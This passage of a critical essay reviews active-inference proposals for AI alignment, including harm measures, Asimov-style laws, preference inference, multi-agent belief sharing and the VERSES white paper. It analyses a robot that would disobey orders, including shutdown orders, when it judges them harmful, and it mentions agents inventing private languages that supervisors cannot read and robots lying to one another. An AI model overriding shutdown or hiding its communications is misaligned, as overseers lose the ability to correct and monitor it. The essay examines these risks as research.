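Here P is the person's own generative model, and d is the data the person has at that time, drawn from past and present states of their senses, actions and brain. Harm is therefore the surprisal of a person's experience under that person's model. In practice, the agent would use free energy, which is an upper bound on this surprisal. An agent is aligned with someone when it has high evidence under their model. An assistant that completes tasks as its user intended fits the user's model of a helpful assistant, while one that behaves unexpectedly is surprising under that model and so misaligned.

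They describe this definition of well-being as fairly established in the active inference literature, and add that equations built on it reproduce known behaviour of biological collectives under harm. That is some reason to think the quantity tracks how organisms respond to danger, but a much weaker reason to think a person's welfare consists of it. They also recognise that alignment in this sense isn't enough, because a rock at rest conforms to everyone's model of rocks without helping anyone.

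The unit raises a further difficulty. Two commuters might each think they have an even chance of being late. One notices only whether he is late, so his harm is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, either way. The other also notices which of eight equally likely songs is on the radio when she arrives, so her harm is ln 16, or 2.77 nats. The definition makes her harm four times his only because she also noticed the song. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate depends on how finely the agent represents the person, and propose choosing the most accurate and least complex representation. But a good representation of the second commuter might well include the songs.

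### Asimov's laws as expected free energy

Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) gave fictional robots three laws. A robot may not injure a human or allow one to come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Da Costa and colleagues use the laws as an illustration and say that they are no practical solution to alignment. (Asimov used them mostly to write about how they fail.)

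Their version of the First Law starts with a robot that cares about one thing, the harm of one person, which they write as FE. It scores an action a by

G(a) = KL[P(FE | a, d) ‖ P(FE | d)] + E[−ln P(o | FE, d)]

where d is now the robot's data. The risk term compares the harm that the robot forecasts under the action with a preferred distribution over harm. The ambiguity term favours situations in which the robot's observations depend closely on how the person is doing. To forecast harm, the robot may have to model a great deal else, but nothing else motivates it.

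They suggest a preferred distribution that either decays exponentially as harm increases or sets a threshold for well-being. They don't discuss that the exponential form makes the robot minimise average harm, apart from an entropy term. The logarithm of the distribution is linear in harm, so if k is the rate of decay, the risk is k times the average harm, minus the entropy of the forecast, minus ln k. A 1 per cent chance of 100 nats of harm then counts the same as 1 nat for certain, so the robot is not especially cautious about catastrophes.

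The entropy causes the same problem here as it did for the warehouse robot. If harm comes in whole nats and each level is e times less probable than the one below it, the preferred distribution gives zero harm a probability of 0.632. When the robot observes harm exactly, a plan that guarantees zero harm has a risk of 0.459 nats, while a plan whose harm follows the preferred distribution has zero risk. The robot therefore chooses the second plan, although it harms the person by 0.58 nats on average. Making each level about 150 times less probable than the last cuts the harmless plan's risk to 0.007 nats, but it also makes the robot nearly an ordinary minimiser of expected harm.

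With several people, the robot needs a preferred distribution over all their harms together. One possibility that Da Costa and colleagues give is to treat everyone equally and independently, by multiplying identical distributions:

P(harm₁, …, harmₙ | d) = P(harm₁ | d) × … × P(harmₙ | d)

With the exponential form, the logarithm of the product depends only on the total harm, so this is less egalitarian than it looks. Ten nats of harm to one person lower the log preference as much as one nat to each of ten people. If the log preference fell with the square of harm instead, concentrating the harm on one person would lower it ten times as much as spreading the harm across ten. Da Costa and colleagues call the choice of joint distribution a complex ethical and societal question and leave it open. Most of the law's moral content lies in that choice, because it determines whom the robot sacrifices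 for whom.

The robot also looks only as far ahead as it thinks the person does. Da Costa and colleagues note that this may be a mistake, since people would want protection from some events they can't foresee. They expect this to be less of a problem when the robot serves several people, because it would then adopt the longest planning horizon among them. A robot that cares only for one child would still plan only as far ahead as it thinks the child does.

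The robot starts with flat preferences over everything except harm and learns further preferences that help it keep harm low. These include obedience and self-protection, which don't appear in the formula. It learns to obey because it finds that disobeying people harms them, and to protect itself because it finds that it can't prevent harm if it no longer exists.

A robot that learns obedience this way gives it only limited weight. If a person assigns a probability of 0.95 to the robot obeying, then disobedience surprises that person by ln 19, or 2.9 nats, more than obedience would. The robot should therefore ignore any order, including an order to shut down, that it expects to harm the person by more than 2.9 nats. If the person expects disobedience half the time, the difference is zero, and the robot has no reason to value obedience in itself. Obedience outranks self-protection, as in Asimov's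 laws, only while the robot's estimates of harm support that ordering.

Da Costa and colleagues accept that such a robot would do what it thought best for people even against their explicit orders. They conclude that its power to intervene should stay limited until it understands better than people do what benefits them. This condition is sensible but hard to check, because the robot estimates well-being from its model of the person, and people would have to judge that model in the cases where it disagreed with them. Their warning about deception also implies that a robot could understand what benefits people without aiming to benefit them.

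### Expecting a traffic jam without wanting one

All of this depends on the claim that a person's world model contains their preferences. A driver might give a traffic jam on Monday morning a probability of 0.8. His harm under the definition is then 0.22 nats if the jam happens and 1.61 nats if the road is clear. A robot that minimized this harm would preserve the jam, even if the driver would prefer a clear road.

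The problem comes from how Da Costa and colleagues interpret the risk term. The term compares a forecast of the world given an action with a forecast that leaves the action open, and they treat the second forecast as the agent's preferences. This can work for things a person controls. Someone forecasts hunger if they don't eat, but generally expects to be fed, and wants to be. The driver, however, can't affect the jam. Its probability is 0.8 whatever he does, so it is also 0.8 when his action is left open. The formula therefore counts whatever a person can't change as preferred, and those are the cases in which help would be most useful.

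Treating expectations as preferences works for the fish in water, which expects what it needs, but much less well for people whose lives have gone badly. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, an essay that starts from a similar picture of the mind, describes a person whose model strongly predicts failure and suffering. Such a person may act in ways that bring the failure about, because that keeps prediction error low. The essay concludes that beliefs and motivations are hardly separable in such a mind. A robot that acted to fulfil this person's predictions would help bring about the failure they expect.

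A commenter on the essay objected that active inference agents don't simply do what they have learned to expect of themselves, and that the ambiguity between beliefs and preferences isn't unique to active inference. In standard expected utility theory, a transformation called Jeffrey-Bolker rotation changes a person's probabilities and utilities together without changing any of their choices. The ambiguity does predate active inference, but it is still a problem for the proposal, whose appeal was that anyone who learned the model would also learn the preferences.

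The obvious fix is to give each person separate forecast and preference distributions, as Champion and colleagues do for artificial agents. A person's well-being is then the log probability of events under their preference distribution. If the driver's preferred probability of a jam is 0.05, his well-being is −3.00 nats in a jam and −0.05 nats on a clear road, so a helpful robot would clear the road.

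This gives the right answer, but now the robot has to tell the two distributions apart. Suppose the driver plans by multiplying them, as the planners built by Kouw's and Nuijten's groups do, and the robot recovers the product. A driver who expects a jam with probability 0.8 and hates jams, with a preference of 0.05, has a combined probability of 0.17 for the jam. So does a driver who is less sure of a jam and minds it less, with a forecast of 0.5 and a preference of 0.17. The robot therefore needs other evidence about what the driver expects, which it could get by asking him what odds he would accept on a jam.

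### How much behaviour can settle

People's actions do provide some of this evidence, if the observer considers what they might not know. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee. She much prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

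To show how costly this mistake can be, they use a bound from earlier work by Viano and colleagues (2021). With R_max for the largest reward and γ for the weight a learner gives to each further step into the future, ignoring the person's own picture of the task can reduce the learner's performance by at most

γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² × (largest mismatch in transition probabilities)

The mismatch is between how the world responds to actions and how the person thinks it does. It is multiplied by 90 times the largest reward when γ = 0.9, and by 9,900 times the largest reward when γ = 0.99. This is a worst case, but it grows quickly as the learner looks further ahead.

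Rane and colleagues then simulated Alice's problem in three grid mazes, where pale squares called notches offered shortcuts through blocks that looked solid. Some simulated walkers knew about the notches and others didn't. In one scenario the walker preferred a pink goal but didn't understand notches and could reach it in only one of the three mazes. A program that inferred only rewards concluded, confidently and wrongly, that the walker preferred the yellow goal, which it had visited twice. A program that inferred the walker's understanding and rewards together got the preference right. The researchers also showed the walks to 100 people, whose judgements were much closer to the second program's.

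This supports part of what Da Costa and colleagues propose. An agent that models what people believe makes better guesses about what they value, and here it could do so from behaviour alone. But the second program succeeded because one maze happened to distinguish between the two explanations, and because both programs relied on the assumption that the walkers pursued their goals fairly competently.

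Without that assumption, more mazes don't help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They suppose that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, for any reward function whatever, some planner produces that behaviour. Three extreme explanations always fit:

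- The person wants nothing in particular, and the planner outputs this behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and the planner is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly that, and the planner is perfectly irrational.

The paper's main result is that an observer can't rule out these explanations by preferring simple ones, even though they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Given any correct explanation, a program can compute the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function, so no correct explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of the three extreme explanations consists of the behaviour plus a few lines of code, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the signs of both the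 planner and the reward function also takes hardly any code, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's true reward function from its exact opposite.

An explanation that people would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify how far each decision reflects a wish and how far a bias, such as the tendency to offer more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this qualitative part of the argument as a conjecture. The formal part depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation was a single character. Still, I know of no good reason to expect that an ordinary language would give the true explanation an advantage.

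The result bears on structure learning. Da Costa and colleagues choose among models, including models of people, by their evidence, which they equate with finding a short description of the data. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this kind of simplicity is insufficient on its own. Da Costa and colleagues also assume that the person minimises expected free energy, which fixes the planner and so rules out the perfectly irrational person and the reversed preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, meaning one about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation cannot supply.

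The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the proposal, but the proposal depends on the assumption that people minimise expected free energy, which is not quite true. People forget things, put them off and let irrelevant numbers influence their judgements. Unless the agent's model accounted for such lapses, it would have to explain them as odd beliefs or preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Da Costa and colleagues propose giving agents the "core knowledge" that psychologists describe humans as using to represent other minds, which could supply some of these assumptions. This seems the most promising part of the plan, and the close agreement between people and the better program in the maze study suggests that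 humans have such knowledge for an agent to copy. The essay on predictive minds suggests that much of what one person wants may be to fit in with what others want, so an agent might learn more from watching five people who interact closely than from watching one of them.

### Simulations of agents that model each other

Researchers have begun to build active inference agents with some theory of mind. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) gave an agent separate beliefs about its own position, its surroundings, the other agent's position and what the other agent believes about the surroundings. To plan, the agent predicts what the other will do, updates its own beliefs accordingly and scores its own options. It then predicts what each of them would observe and repeats the cycle for further steps.

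They tested it in two tasks on a grid of nine squares, alongside an agent that had no theory of mind. In the first, the agents started in opposite corners and had to swap places. Two ordinary agents headed through the central square, collided and stayed stuck. The agent with theory of mind predicted that the other would take the centre, so it went round that square. In the second task, both agents knew of an apple in one corner. Two ordinary agents went for it and one got nothing. The agent with theory of mind left that apple to the other. It put a probability of 0.95 on setting off towards a different square, and found another apple there.

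These demonstrations each show a single case. Pitliya and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't collect statistics over repeated runs with different random seeds, and that they told the agent the other's goals and gave it a fixed model of the other. The agent therefore didn't have to infer any preferences. It coordinated well, but selfishly. It scored plans only by its own preference prior, and gave up the first apple because it expected not to get it.

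Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separate predicting a partner from caring about one. Their agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator nothing. An agent scores its actions by

G_social = (1 − λ) G_self + λ G_other

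where G_self and G_other are the expected payoffs of the agent and its partner with the sign reversed, and λ is the weight on the partner's outcome. A second component learns to predict the partner from its past moves, by tracking how cooperative, reciprocal, consistent and caring it seems to be. When that component is on, the score also includes a term for learning how much the partner cares.

They compared three kinds of agent over 100 rounds, with 25 random seeds for each pairing. Pairs of self-interested agents that didn't learn about each other never cooperated, and neither did pairs that learned to predict each other but kept λ at zero. When agents had the same ability to predict and λ was 0.6, both cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds. Learning helped a little near the boundary, where it raised mutual cooperation from 47 to 53 per cent for an agent with λ at 0.4 and a partner at 0.7.

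Caring also put an agent at a disadvantage against a self-interested partner. With λ at 0.6, it kept cooperating while its partner defected, and ended up 4.99 points per round behind. Against a partner that always defected, it predicted the defections almost perfectly and cooperated anyway.

This follows from the payoffs. If the agent thinks its partner will cooperate with probability q, cooperating lowers its own score by 1 + q points on average and raises the partner's by 4 − q. Weighting the two by 1 − λ and λ gives cooperation a net advantage of 5λ − 1 − q. At λ = 0.6 this is 2 − q, which is positive whatever the partner does and largest when the partner is certain to defect, because a defector gains most from the agent's cooperation. At λ = 0.3, an agent that looks one move ahead should favour cooperating with partners that will probably defect and defecting against partners that will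 probably cooperate. The patterns at both values of λ are strange, and predicting the partner better does not make them less so.

Planning further ahead can increase cooperation when the partner reciprocates. Against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, an agent with λ = 0.3 cooperated in 47 per cent of rounds when it planned one move ahead and in 95 per cent when it planned two. Albarracin and colleagues take this to mean that planning amplifies whatever the agent's model of its partner implies, and does not by itself favour cooperation.

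These experiments support the warning by Da Costa and colleagues that empathy in their sense doesn't bring benevolence. The designer has to add concern for others separately, here by setting λ. Albarracin and colleagues accept that any system that separated prediction from concern in this way should show the same effect. In their view, active inference adds a common unit in which an agent can weigh its own preferences, its partner's welfare and the value of information.

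The simulations don't test the harder half of the proposal. The agents read both players' payoffs from a table, so nothing in the game resembles a jam that someone expects but doesn't want. The preference vectors in the underlying active inference model don't determine what the agents do. The partner's hidden qualities concern how it behaves and how much it cares, but the agent knows from the start what the partner wants.

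Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ vary, so that an agent withdraws its concern from partners that exploit it. That makes sense between equals in a game, but an assistant that serves people would then care more or less about someone depending on what it inferred about their character. It would infer this from the same kind of ambiguous behaviour it uses to infer what they want.

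## Proposals for ecosystems of agents and people that share beliefs

An agent that has to infer what people want from their behaviour will often be unsure. Its job would be easier if people and agents could tell each other what they believed. In a white paper published in 2022 and revised in January 2024, Friston and colleagues propose a network whose nodes would include people, robots, vehicles and sensors, all sharing beliefs about a world they model in common. They expect the most capable AI to emerge from such a network, and they want humans to be "integral participants" in it.

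The proposal matters for alignment because the white paper also claims that "shared goals emerge from shared narratives, which are provided by shared generative models". If this is right, people and machines that come to model the world in the same way will also come to want the same things, without anyone having to write those things down.

### Messages about a shared world

The white paper illustrates the idea with an elephant in a large dark room. Someone alone could feel their way around until they had found a tail, some legs and a trunk, and conclude that the room contained an elephant. Six people spread around the room could reach that conclusion much sooner by calling out what they felt. But they would all have to mean the same thing by "trunk", and they would have to separate what is common to everyone (the animal) from what is particular to each of them (their position).

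A generative model is a product of smaller distributions called factors. One factor might describe where an object is and another what it is. Engineers draw such a model as a factor graph, with factors as nodes and messages passing along the lines between them. Each agent is a cluster of nodes. Two agents communicate when both have a copy of a factor and exchange messages about it. For example, two heating controllers in one building could share a factor for the weather outside while keeping separate factors for their own rooms.

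A message carries a probability distribution instead of a single answer, so the receiver learns how confident the sender is. It also has to identify its source and the factor it concerns. For this, the white paper proposes an addressing system based on location in space. It cites P2874, a working group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) that was developing open standards for a "Spatial Web", and describes a common protocol of this kind as the first step towards the network.

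No agent could attend to every message, so each would choose those with the greatest expected information gain, the same criterion an agent in a maze uses when it chooses to read the cue. Friston and colleagues describe this problem of choosing messages as solved "in principle", at least in simple cases.

It is less clear how people would take part. They don't hold their beliefs as lists of probabilities, and would presumably have to communicate in ordinary language. The white paper questions whether natural language could work unmodified as a shared language for humans and machines. A person's messages would therefore need translating into the network's factors, and the translator would have a lot of influence over how the network represented that person's beliefs.

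### A timetable for shared intelligence

The white paper sets out four stages of development beyond present AI, each with a timeframe.

| Stage | What the AI can do | Proof of principle | Deployment at scale | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient | Responds to its senses, and plans to gain information and meet its preferences | Established | Provisional | 6 months |
| Sophisticated | Plans by asking what it would come to believe after each action | Established | Provisional | 1 year |
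| Sympathetic | Recognises the dispositions of users and other AIs, and takes their perspective | Provisional | Provisional | 2 years |
| Shared | Forms a collective with people and other agents | Aspirational | Aspirational | 8 years |

"Sentient" here means responsive to sensory impressions and doesn't imply consciousness. The second stage is meant to correspond to what most people call artificial general intelligence, and the fourth to superintelligence. Counting from the first version of the paper, sympathetic AI was due by the end of 2024 and shared intelligence is due by the end of 2030. The 2024 revision kept the same intervals, so counting from it instead would make each date about a year later.

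All twenty people named on the paper list VERSES as an affiliation, and two of them, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, founded the company. VERSES funded all the work and was selling software built on active inference, which the paper recommends as the way to build advanced AI. This commercial interest is a reason to be more suspicious of the paper's timetable of one year to general intelligence, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

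### What the white paper claims for alignment

The ethics section of the white paper treats alignment as part of a broader capacity for sympathy. Agents have this capacity if they can share parts of their generative models, take each other's perspective and understand the world similarly enough to coordinate. Shared models are supposed to give AI a theory of mind. But the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments in the previous section showed that an agent can predict its partner well without caring about it, so a theory of mind is not enough for alignment.

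The white paper also argues that the network must protect people's individuality "for architectural reasons". Each person has lived a different life and so knows something nobody else does, and a collective of near-identical members, like an ant colony, would lose that knowledge. This protection is weaker than it sounds because it depends on the information each person adds, and a person whose experience closely matches a neighbour's adds very little.

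Friston and colleagues warn that such ecosystems could reach undesirable equilibria, including ones that lose a healthy diversity of perspectives or resemble predators living off prey. They say that any design must guard against abuses of power. Since they don't think technical means can remove harmful bias, they call for some combination of social policy, regulation and ethical norms.

The concern about power is well founded. In a hierarchical network, some of the higher nodes can control which messages the lower ones select, so whoever ran those nodes could decide what everyone else heard. The paper raises the question of authority but proposes no way to limit it.

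Maintaining diversity is also a problem for the design, because agents share beliefs in order to become more alike. The white paper says that sharing limits both conformity and eccentricity, and that unusual beliefs can arise but can't be the norm in the population. Unusual beliefs can't be the norm by definition, and this gives no assurance that others in the network will consider an unusual belief that is correct.

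### Three sentinels and a common language

In *Federated inference and belief sharing*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2024) tested the basic mechanism in simulation. Three agents sat back to back, each seeing about a third of the horizon, and watched for a visitor that could be a friend or a predator. The visitor could be at any of nine positions around them. The agents could tell friend from predator only at close range, and they had to infer motion from successive positions. Each agent broadcast its beliefs about the visitor's position, distance and disposition, and heard the other two but not itself.

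In one run, the visitor circled the agents for eight time steps. The first agent saw it at once and announced where it expected the visitor to go. By the third step, the third agent was confident of the visitor's location without having seen it. When the researchers cut off communication, that agent became confident only at the fifth step, when the visitor came into view. But communication also slightly raised the first agent's free energy on one step, because the others' less certain reports had distracted it.

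Communication helped even more with learning. The researchers removed one agent's knowledge of how the visitor's position related to what the agent saw. When it could hear the other two agents, it learned this well enough to match them after about 64 episodes, but when it couldn't, it still hadn't learned it properly after 512.

The agents could also develop their own language. When all three started with random associations between positions and "words", they had nearly identical vocabularies after about 128 episodes. Their language differed from the one in the earlier simulations, so agents from the two groups wouldn't have understood each other. Friston and colleagues present this as a possible benefit for privacy, since outsiders can't decode such a language without the same beliefs. It is a drawback for people who want to supervise the agents. One argument for active inference was that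 people could read an agent's model, which is harder when the agents invent their own language.

These simulations are useful demonstrations of how agents can pool what they know. They provide no evidence about agents with different goals, because the simulated agents had no preferences about what they observed. Each looked wherever it expected to learn most, and none stood to gain or lose from what the others believed.

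### Counting the same belief twice

The sentinels sent each other their posterior beliefs, which combine what the sender believed beforehand with the evidence it has seen since. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that agents therefore inherit each other's priors as well as evidence, and compare the resulting consensus to a "hive mind".

Sharing beliefs can be dangerous because agents can become almost certain of something without any new evidence. For example, two robots are looking for a pallet that is in either bay A or bay B. Both start with a probability of 0.6 for bay A, and neither has looked. Each tells the other its belief and treats the message it receives as new evidence. A probability of 0.6 is odds of 1.5 to 1, so each robot multiplies its own odds by the other's and gets 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 0.69. As they keep sharing their updated beliefs, the probability rises to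 0.84, then 0.96, and then above 0.998 after the fourth exchange, although neither robot has looked in either bay.

The sentinels couldn't hear themselves, so that none of them would count its own belief directly. But an agent's belief still comes back to it in the next message from somebody else.

In *Belief sharing*, Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024) produced this effect in simulated agents searching a network of locations for an object. Two agents started with a slight belief that the object was at one of two locations. They grew steadily more confident even though the researchers kept them from gathering any evidence about where it was, a result the researchers call an echo chamber.

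A second simulation had four agents that began with a strong, false belief that the object was at location 1. They could move, and all eventually visited location 1 and failed to see the object. Each agent still could not rule the location out, because the messages from the other three outweighed its own observation. The researchers call this self-doubt.

With the sensor they used, an agent standing where the object is sees it with probability 0.8, and an agent standing elsewhere gets a false sighting with probability 0.2. An empty look therefore divides the odds on that location by 4. An agent that starts with a probability of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, would need four empty looks on its own to bring the probability below a half. If it hears from three other equally confident agents, its odds after one empty look and one round of messages are 99⁴/4, or about 24 million to 1, so it becomes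 far more certain that the object is there despite having looked and found nothing.

The remedy, which Çatal and colleagues call likelihood sharing, is for each agent to leave out its prior and report only how probable its latest observation would be if the object were at each location. Robots that haven't looked then have nothing to report, and stay at 0.6. When four agents each look once and find nothing, sharing these likelihoods lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.28. When the researchers reran both simulations with this rule, the echo chamber and the self-doubt disappeared.

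The researchers then compared the methods using every combination of starting positions and object locations, with five runs of each. Agents that shared likelihoods found the object about as often as agents that shared posteriors, and both did better than agents that didn't communicate. Sharing likelihoods instead of posteriors therefore prevented the failures that the researchers had produced by choosing the agents' starting beliefs, but it didn't improve ordinary searches. Those starting beliefs are plausible, since any group that has worked together for a while will have beliefs in common, but the experiments don't show how often a real network would get into this state.

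Likelihood sharing also assumes that the agents' errors are independent. If all four agents' cameras had the same fault, four looks that found nothing would provide little more evidence than one. Çatal and colleagues point out that the method also assumes every agent reports honestly.

Another solution lets agents go on sending posteriors but removes the part they have in common. If n agents share a prior P(s) and each arrives at its own posterior Qᵢ(s), the correct combined belief is

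Q(s) ∝ Q₁(s) × … × Qₙ(s) / P(s)ⁿ⁻¹

For the two robots, this gives odds of 2.25/1.5, which is 1.5 again. *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference* (2026) extends the correction to a wider family of distributions. Each robot counts the shared belief once and adds only what its new data contribute, which gives exactly the result a central computer would have computed from all the data.

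The same paper finds that robots also make this mistake when they plan. Suppose two robots each hold the same 50/50 belief about the pallet, and either could settle the matter by looking in bay A. Each expects to gain 0.693 nats of information by looking. If both go, the team still gains only 0.693 nats, not 1.386, and one trip is wasted. Robots with identical beliefs are especially likely to do this, because they all rate the same place as the most informative. To avoid crowding round the same bay, they have to score the team's plan as a whole.

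### Choosing whom to listen to

Correct arithmetic helps an agent only with the messages it receives. In the proposed ecosystem, each agent chooses sources by expected information gain, which it calculates from its own model, including its beliefs about who is reliable.

Suppose an agent thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and can ask one of two others about it. It thinks the one who usually agrees with it is right nine times in ten, and the other six times in ten. It expects to gain 0.368 nats of information from the first and 0.020 from the second, so it asks the first. If it has the two reliabilities the wrong way round, it still expects the same gains and asks the first, and it may never hear enough from the second to discover its mistake.

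Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues (2022) built a social network of active inference agents in *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference*. Each agent had beliefs about two mutually exclusive ideas, posted a hashtag to show which it favoured, and chose whose posts to read. The researchers gave the agents an "epistemic confirmation bias", a prior belief that like-minded agents provide better information. Agents could also form habits, so reading another agent's posts made them more likely to read that agent again. The network formed echo chambers, and agents that became certain of an idea were very hard to persuade otherwise.

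The researchers put the bias in by hand, so the simulation doesn't show that active inference agents would acquire it on their own. It does show that an agent can seek information and still keep the bias. These agents sought information from people who agreed with them, rather than from people who disagreed, because they expected to find it there.

Overconfidence makes things worse even without the bias. An agent that gives a claim a probability of 0.99 can expect at most 0.056 nats of information from any message about it, however good the source. If attending to messages takes any effort, the agent will soon attend to something else. A group whose members had convinced each other to the point of near certainty would therefore lose interest in the messages that could correct them.

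Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch (2018), in *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers*, found that echo chambers could form even among simulated agents that made no errors in applying Bayes' rule, and that larger networks encouraged them. Truthful broadcasts to the whole network reduced the effect without removing it, and worked better on newer members. This is a concern for a proposal that ends in a planetary network. The simulated agents didn't use active inference, but the result concerns the structure of the network, which wouldn't obviously change with a different kind of agent.

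The white paper mentions echo chambers in a footnote to its remark that the selection of messages is a solved problem. The footnote cites Albarracin and colleagues, whose results suggest that selection is a more important problem than double counting. Designers can fix double counting, at least when they know what the agents have in common, but they have no comparable fix for an agent that is wrong about whom to trust.

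### From shared beliefs to shared goals

If all of this worked and the agents and people in a network agreed on every fact, they would also share goals, according to the claim about shared narratives.

Roman Leventov, who has written about AI safety from the standpoint of active inference, has argued for a similar order of priorities. He thinks people should aim to align the models that they and AI systems use to understand the world, and that goal alignment will then follow. This is partly persuasive, because many apparent conflicts over goals are disagreements about facts. A nurse and a hospital robot may share the goal of keeping a patient comfortable, but if the robot doesn't know that a drug causes nausea, it will keep offering the drug and the nurse will keep taking it away. Correcting the robot's model ends the dispute.

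Active inference seems to strengthen the argument because it places preferences among an agent's prior beliefs. Two agents that share their whole generative model, including those preferences, have the same goals. But that agreement on goals was part of what they shared at the start, and somebody still had to bring it about. The network in the white paper shares only some factors. Two agents could share every factor that describes their surroundings and still have different preference priors.

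Agents can even have the same preference prior and still conflict. Suppose two warehouse robots share a dock that can charge only one robot a night. They agree about the dock, the state of both batteries and what each robot wants. Each assigns a preferred probability of 0.9 to "I charge tonight". The two priors are identical, but "I" refers to a different robot in each.

If the robots toss a coin for the dock, each has a risk of 0.511 nats. If the first robot gets the dock with probability 0.9, its risk falls to zero and the other's rises to 1.758 nats. No arrangement brings both risks to zero, because only one robot can have the dock. Sharing information would not help, since both robots already understand the situation accurately.

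This is the zero-sum objection, and it applies directly to the white paper, where an agent grades outcomes by how likely it is that "this would happen to me". The elephant example depended on separating what is common to everyone from what is particular to each person. An agent's preferences about what happens to itself are particular to that agent, so the network would not share them.

A designer could replace both preferences with "the robot with the emptier battery charges tonight". The robots would then want the same thing, and they could use their shared beliefs to work out which of them should have the dock. This is a sensible way to build a fleet with one owner, but the designer has changed what the robots want without giving them any new facts. People who want the same house, job or piece of land don't have a designer who can change their preferences for them.

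A defender could answer that a complete model of the world includes what is fair, so agents who disagree about who should have the dock don't yet share a model. This makes the claim true by definition, but sharing a model then requires agreement on what is fair, which is the hard part of alignment and most of what people hoped to get from the network.

### Equilibria between agents that want different things

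Theorists who use active inference can describe agents with different preferences using a free-energy equilibrium. This is a set of plans, one for each agent, in which no agent could lower its own free energy by changing only its own plan. It resembles the Nash equilibrium of game theory, but also allows for agents whose free energy includes a penalty for departing from their habits.

In a simple version, agent i chooses actions with probabilities qᵢ, has prior habits pᵢ, and has a free energy of

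Fᵢ = E[costᵢ] + KL[qᵢ ‖ pᵢ]

Agent i's loss is minus its log preference for the outcome, and depends on what every agent does. Given the others' behaviour, agent i minimises its objective by making qᵢ(a) proportional to pᵢ(a) × exp(−expected lossᵢ of a). At an equilibrium, this holds for all the agents at once.

Suppose each robot can head for the dock or stay away, with no prior habit either way. If both go, they block each other and neither charges. If each robot's preferred probability of charging is 0.9, charging is worth ln 9, or 2.197 nats. In the only equilibrium, each robot goes with probability 0.67. Both go on 45 per cent of nights and neither goes on 11 per cent, so the dock is idle more than half the time, even though the robots know everything about each other, including these probabilities.

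Shared beliefs can help if collisions are harmful enough. Suppose a collision carries a further penalty of 5 nats for each robot. There are now two lopsided equilibria, with an even one in between. In each lopsided equilibrium, one robot goes to the dock with probability 0.89 and the other with probability about 0.015, and the dock is in use on 88 per cent of nights. If both robots believe that the first has the dock on odd nights and the second on even nights, each does best by roughly keeping to its turn. The shared narrative then solves their coordination problem without either robot caring about the other's battery.

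However, the shared belief that "the first robot has the dock every night" is just as stable as a belief in taking turns, and it lets the robots predict each other just as accurately. The white paper describes maximising model evidence as making the world as predictable as possible, which agents achieve when each can predict the other. That objective gives them no reason to prefer taking turns to always giving one robot the dock. The paper's warning about equilibria that resemble predators and prey fits this case well.

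Friston and colleagues also point out that each agent in a group may have settled where it can't lower its own free energy, while the group as a whole has not reached its best arrangement. They say it is an open question how agents should change their models to lower the free energy of the collective and not just their own. This is one of the central questions for alignment, and it also raises the question of how much each member's free energy should count towards the total.

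Agents that want different things also have a reason to send false messages. For example, a robot could falsely report an empty battery to get the dock. The simulations of belief sharing all assumed that no agent would lie.

### The state of the programme in 2026

The white paper's date for sympathetic AI has passed, even on the generous reading. Researchers have built agents with some theory of mind, but these agents only swap places on a grid of nine squares or play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs they already know. This work provides a proof of principle that an agent can predict another agent in a very small world. No one has demonstrated anything like the shared intelligence of the fourth stage, in which such agents and people would form a collective.

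AXIOM, the arcade-game system, is the programme's best evidence that an agent can learn a world model quickly, which any of the stages would require. But AXIOM played alone and the games supplied the score, so its results don't show whether agents that share beliefs come to share goals. The spatial standard was still under development when Friston and colleagues revised the white paper. Once finished, it would let machines agree on how to address a message about a place, but it wouldn't settle whether they should believe the message.

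The company behind the proposal has since given up on it. VERSES AI (2026) announced in February that René and Mapes had resigned for personal reasons, and that it would concentrate on near-term revenue, starting with financial services. VERSES AI's *VERSES® Expands Commercial Relationship with Major Global Investment Firm* (2026) reports that by April the company had built an active inference model of financial markets to inform an investment firm's asset allocation, and was extending a consulting arrangement to assess how well its models worked there.

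A week later, VERSES AI licensed Genius, its main product, and AXIOM to Prodigii for ten years. *Prodigii Licenses VERSES® Technology* (VERSES AI, 2026) calls AXIOM the world's first "digital brain". Prodigii was to pay $350,000 upfront and at least $125,000 a quarter, for a minimum of $5.35 million over the ten years. These are small sums for a company that had promised a route to superintelligence. In June, less than two months after announcing the licence, VERSES AI (2026) said that it was discontinuing its AI operations. Friston resigned and the Prodigii licence ended.

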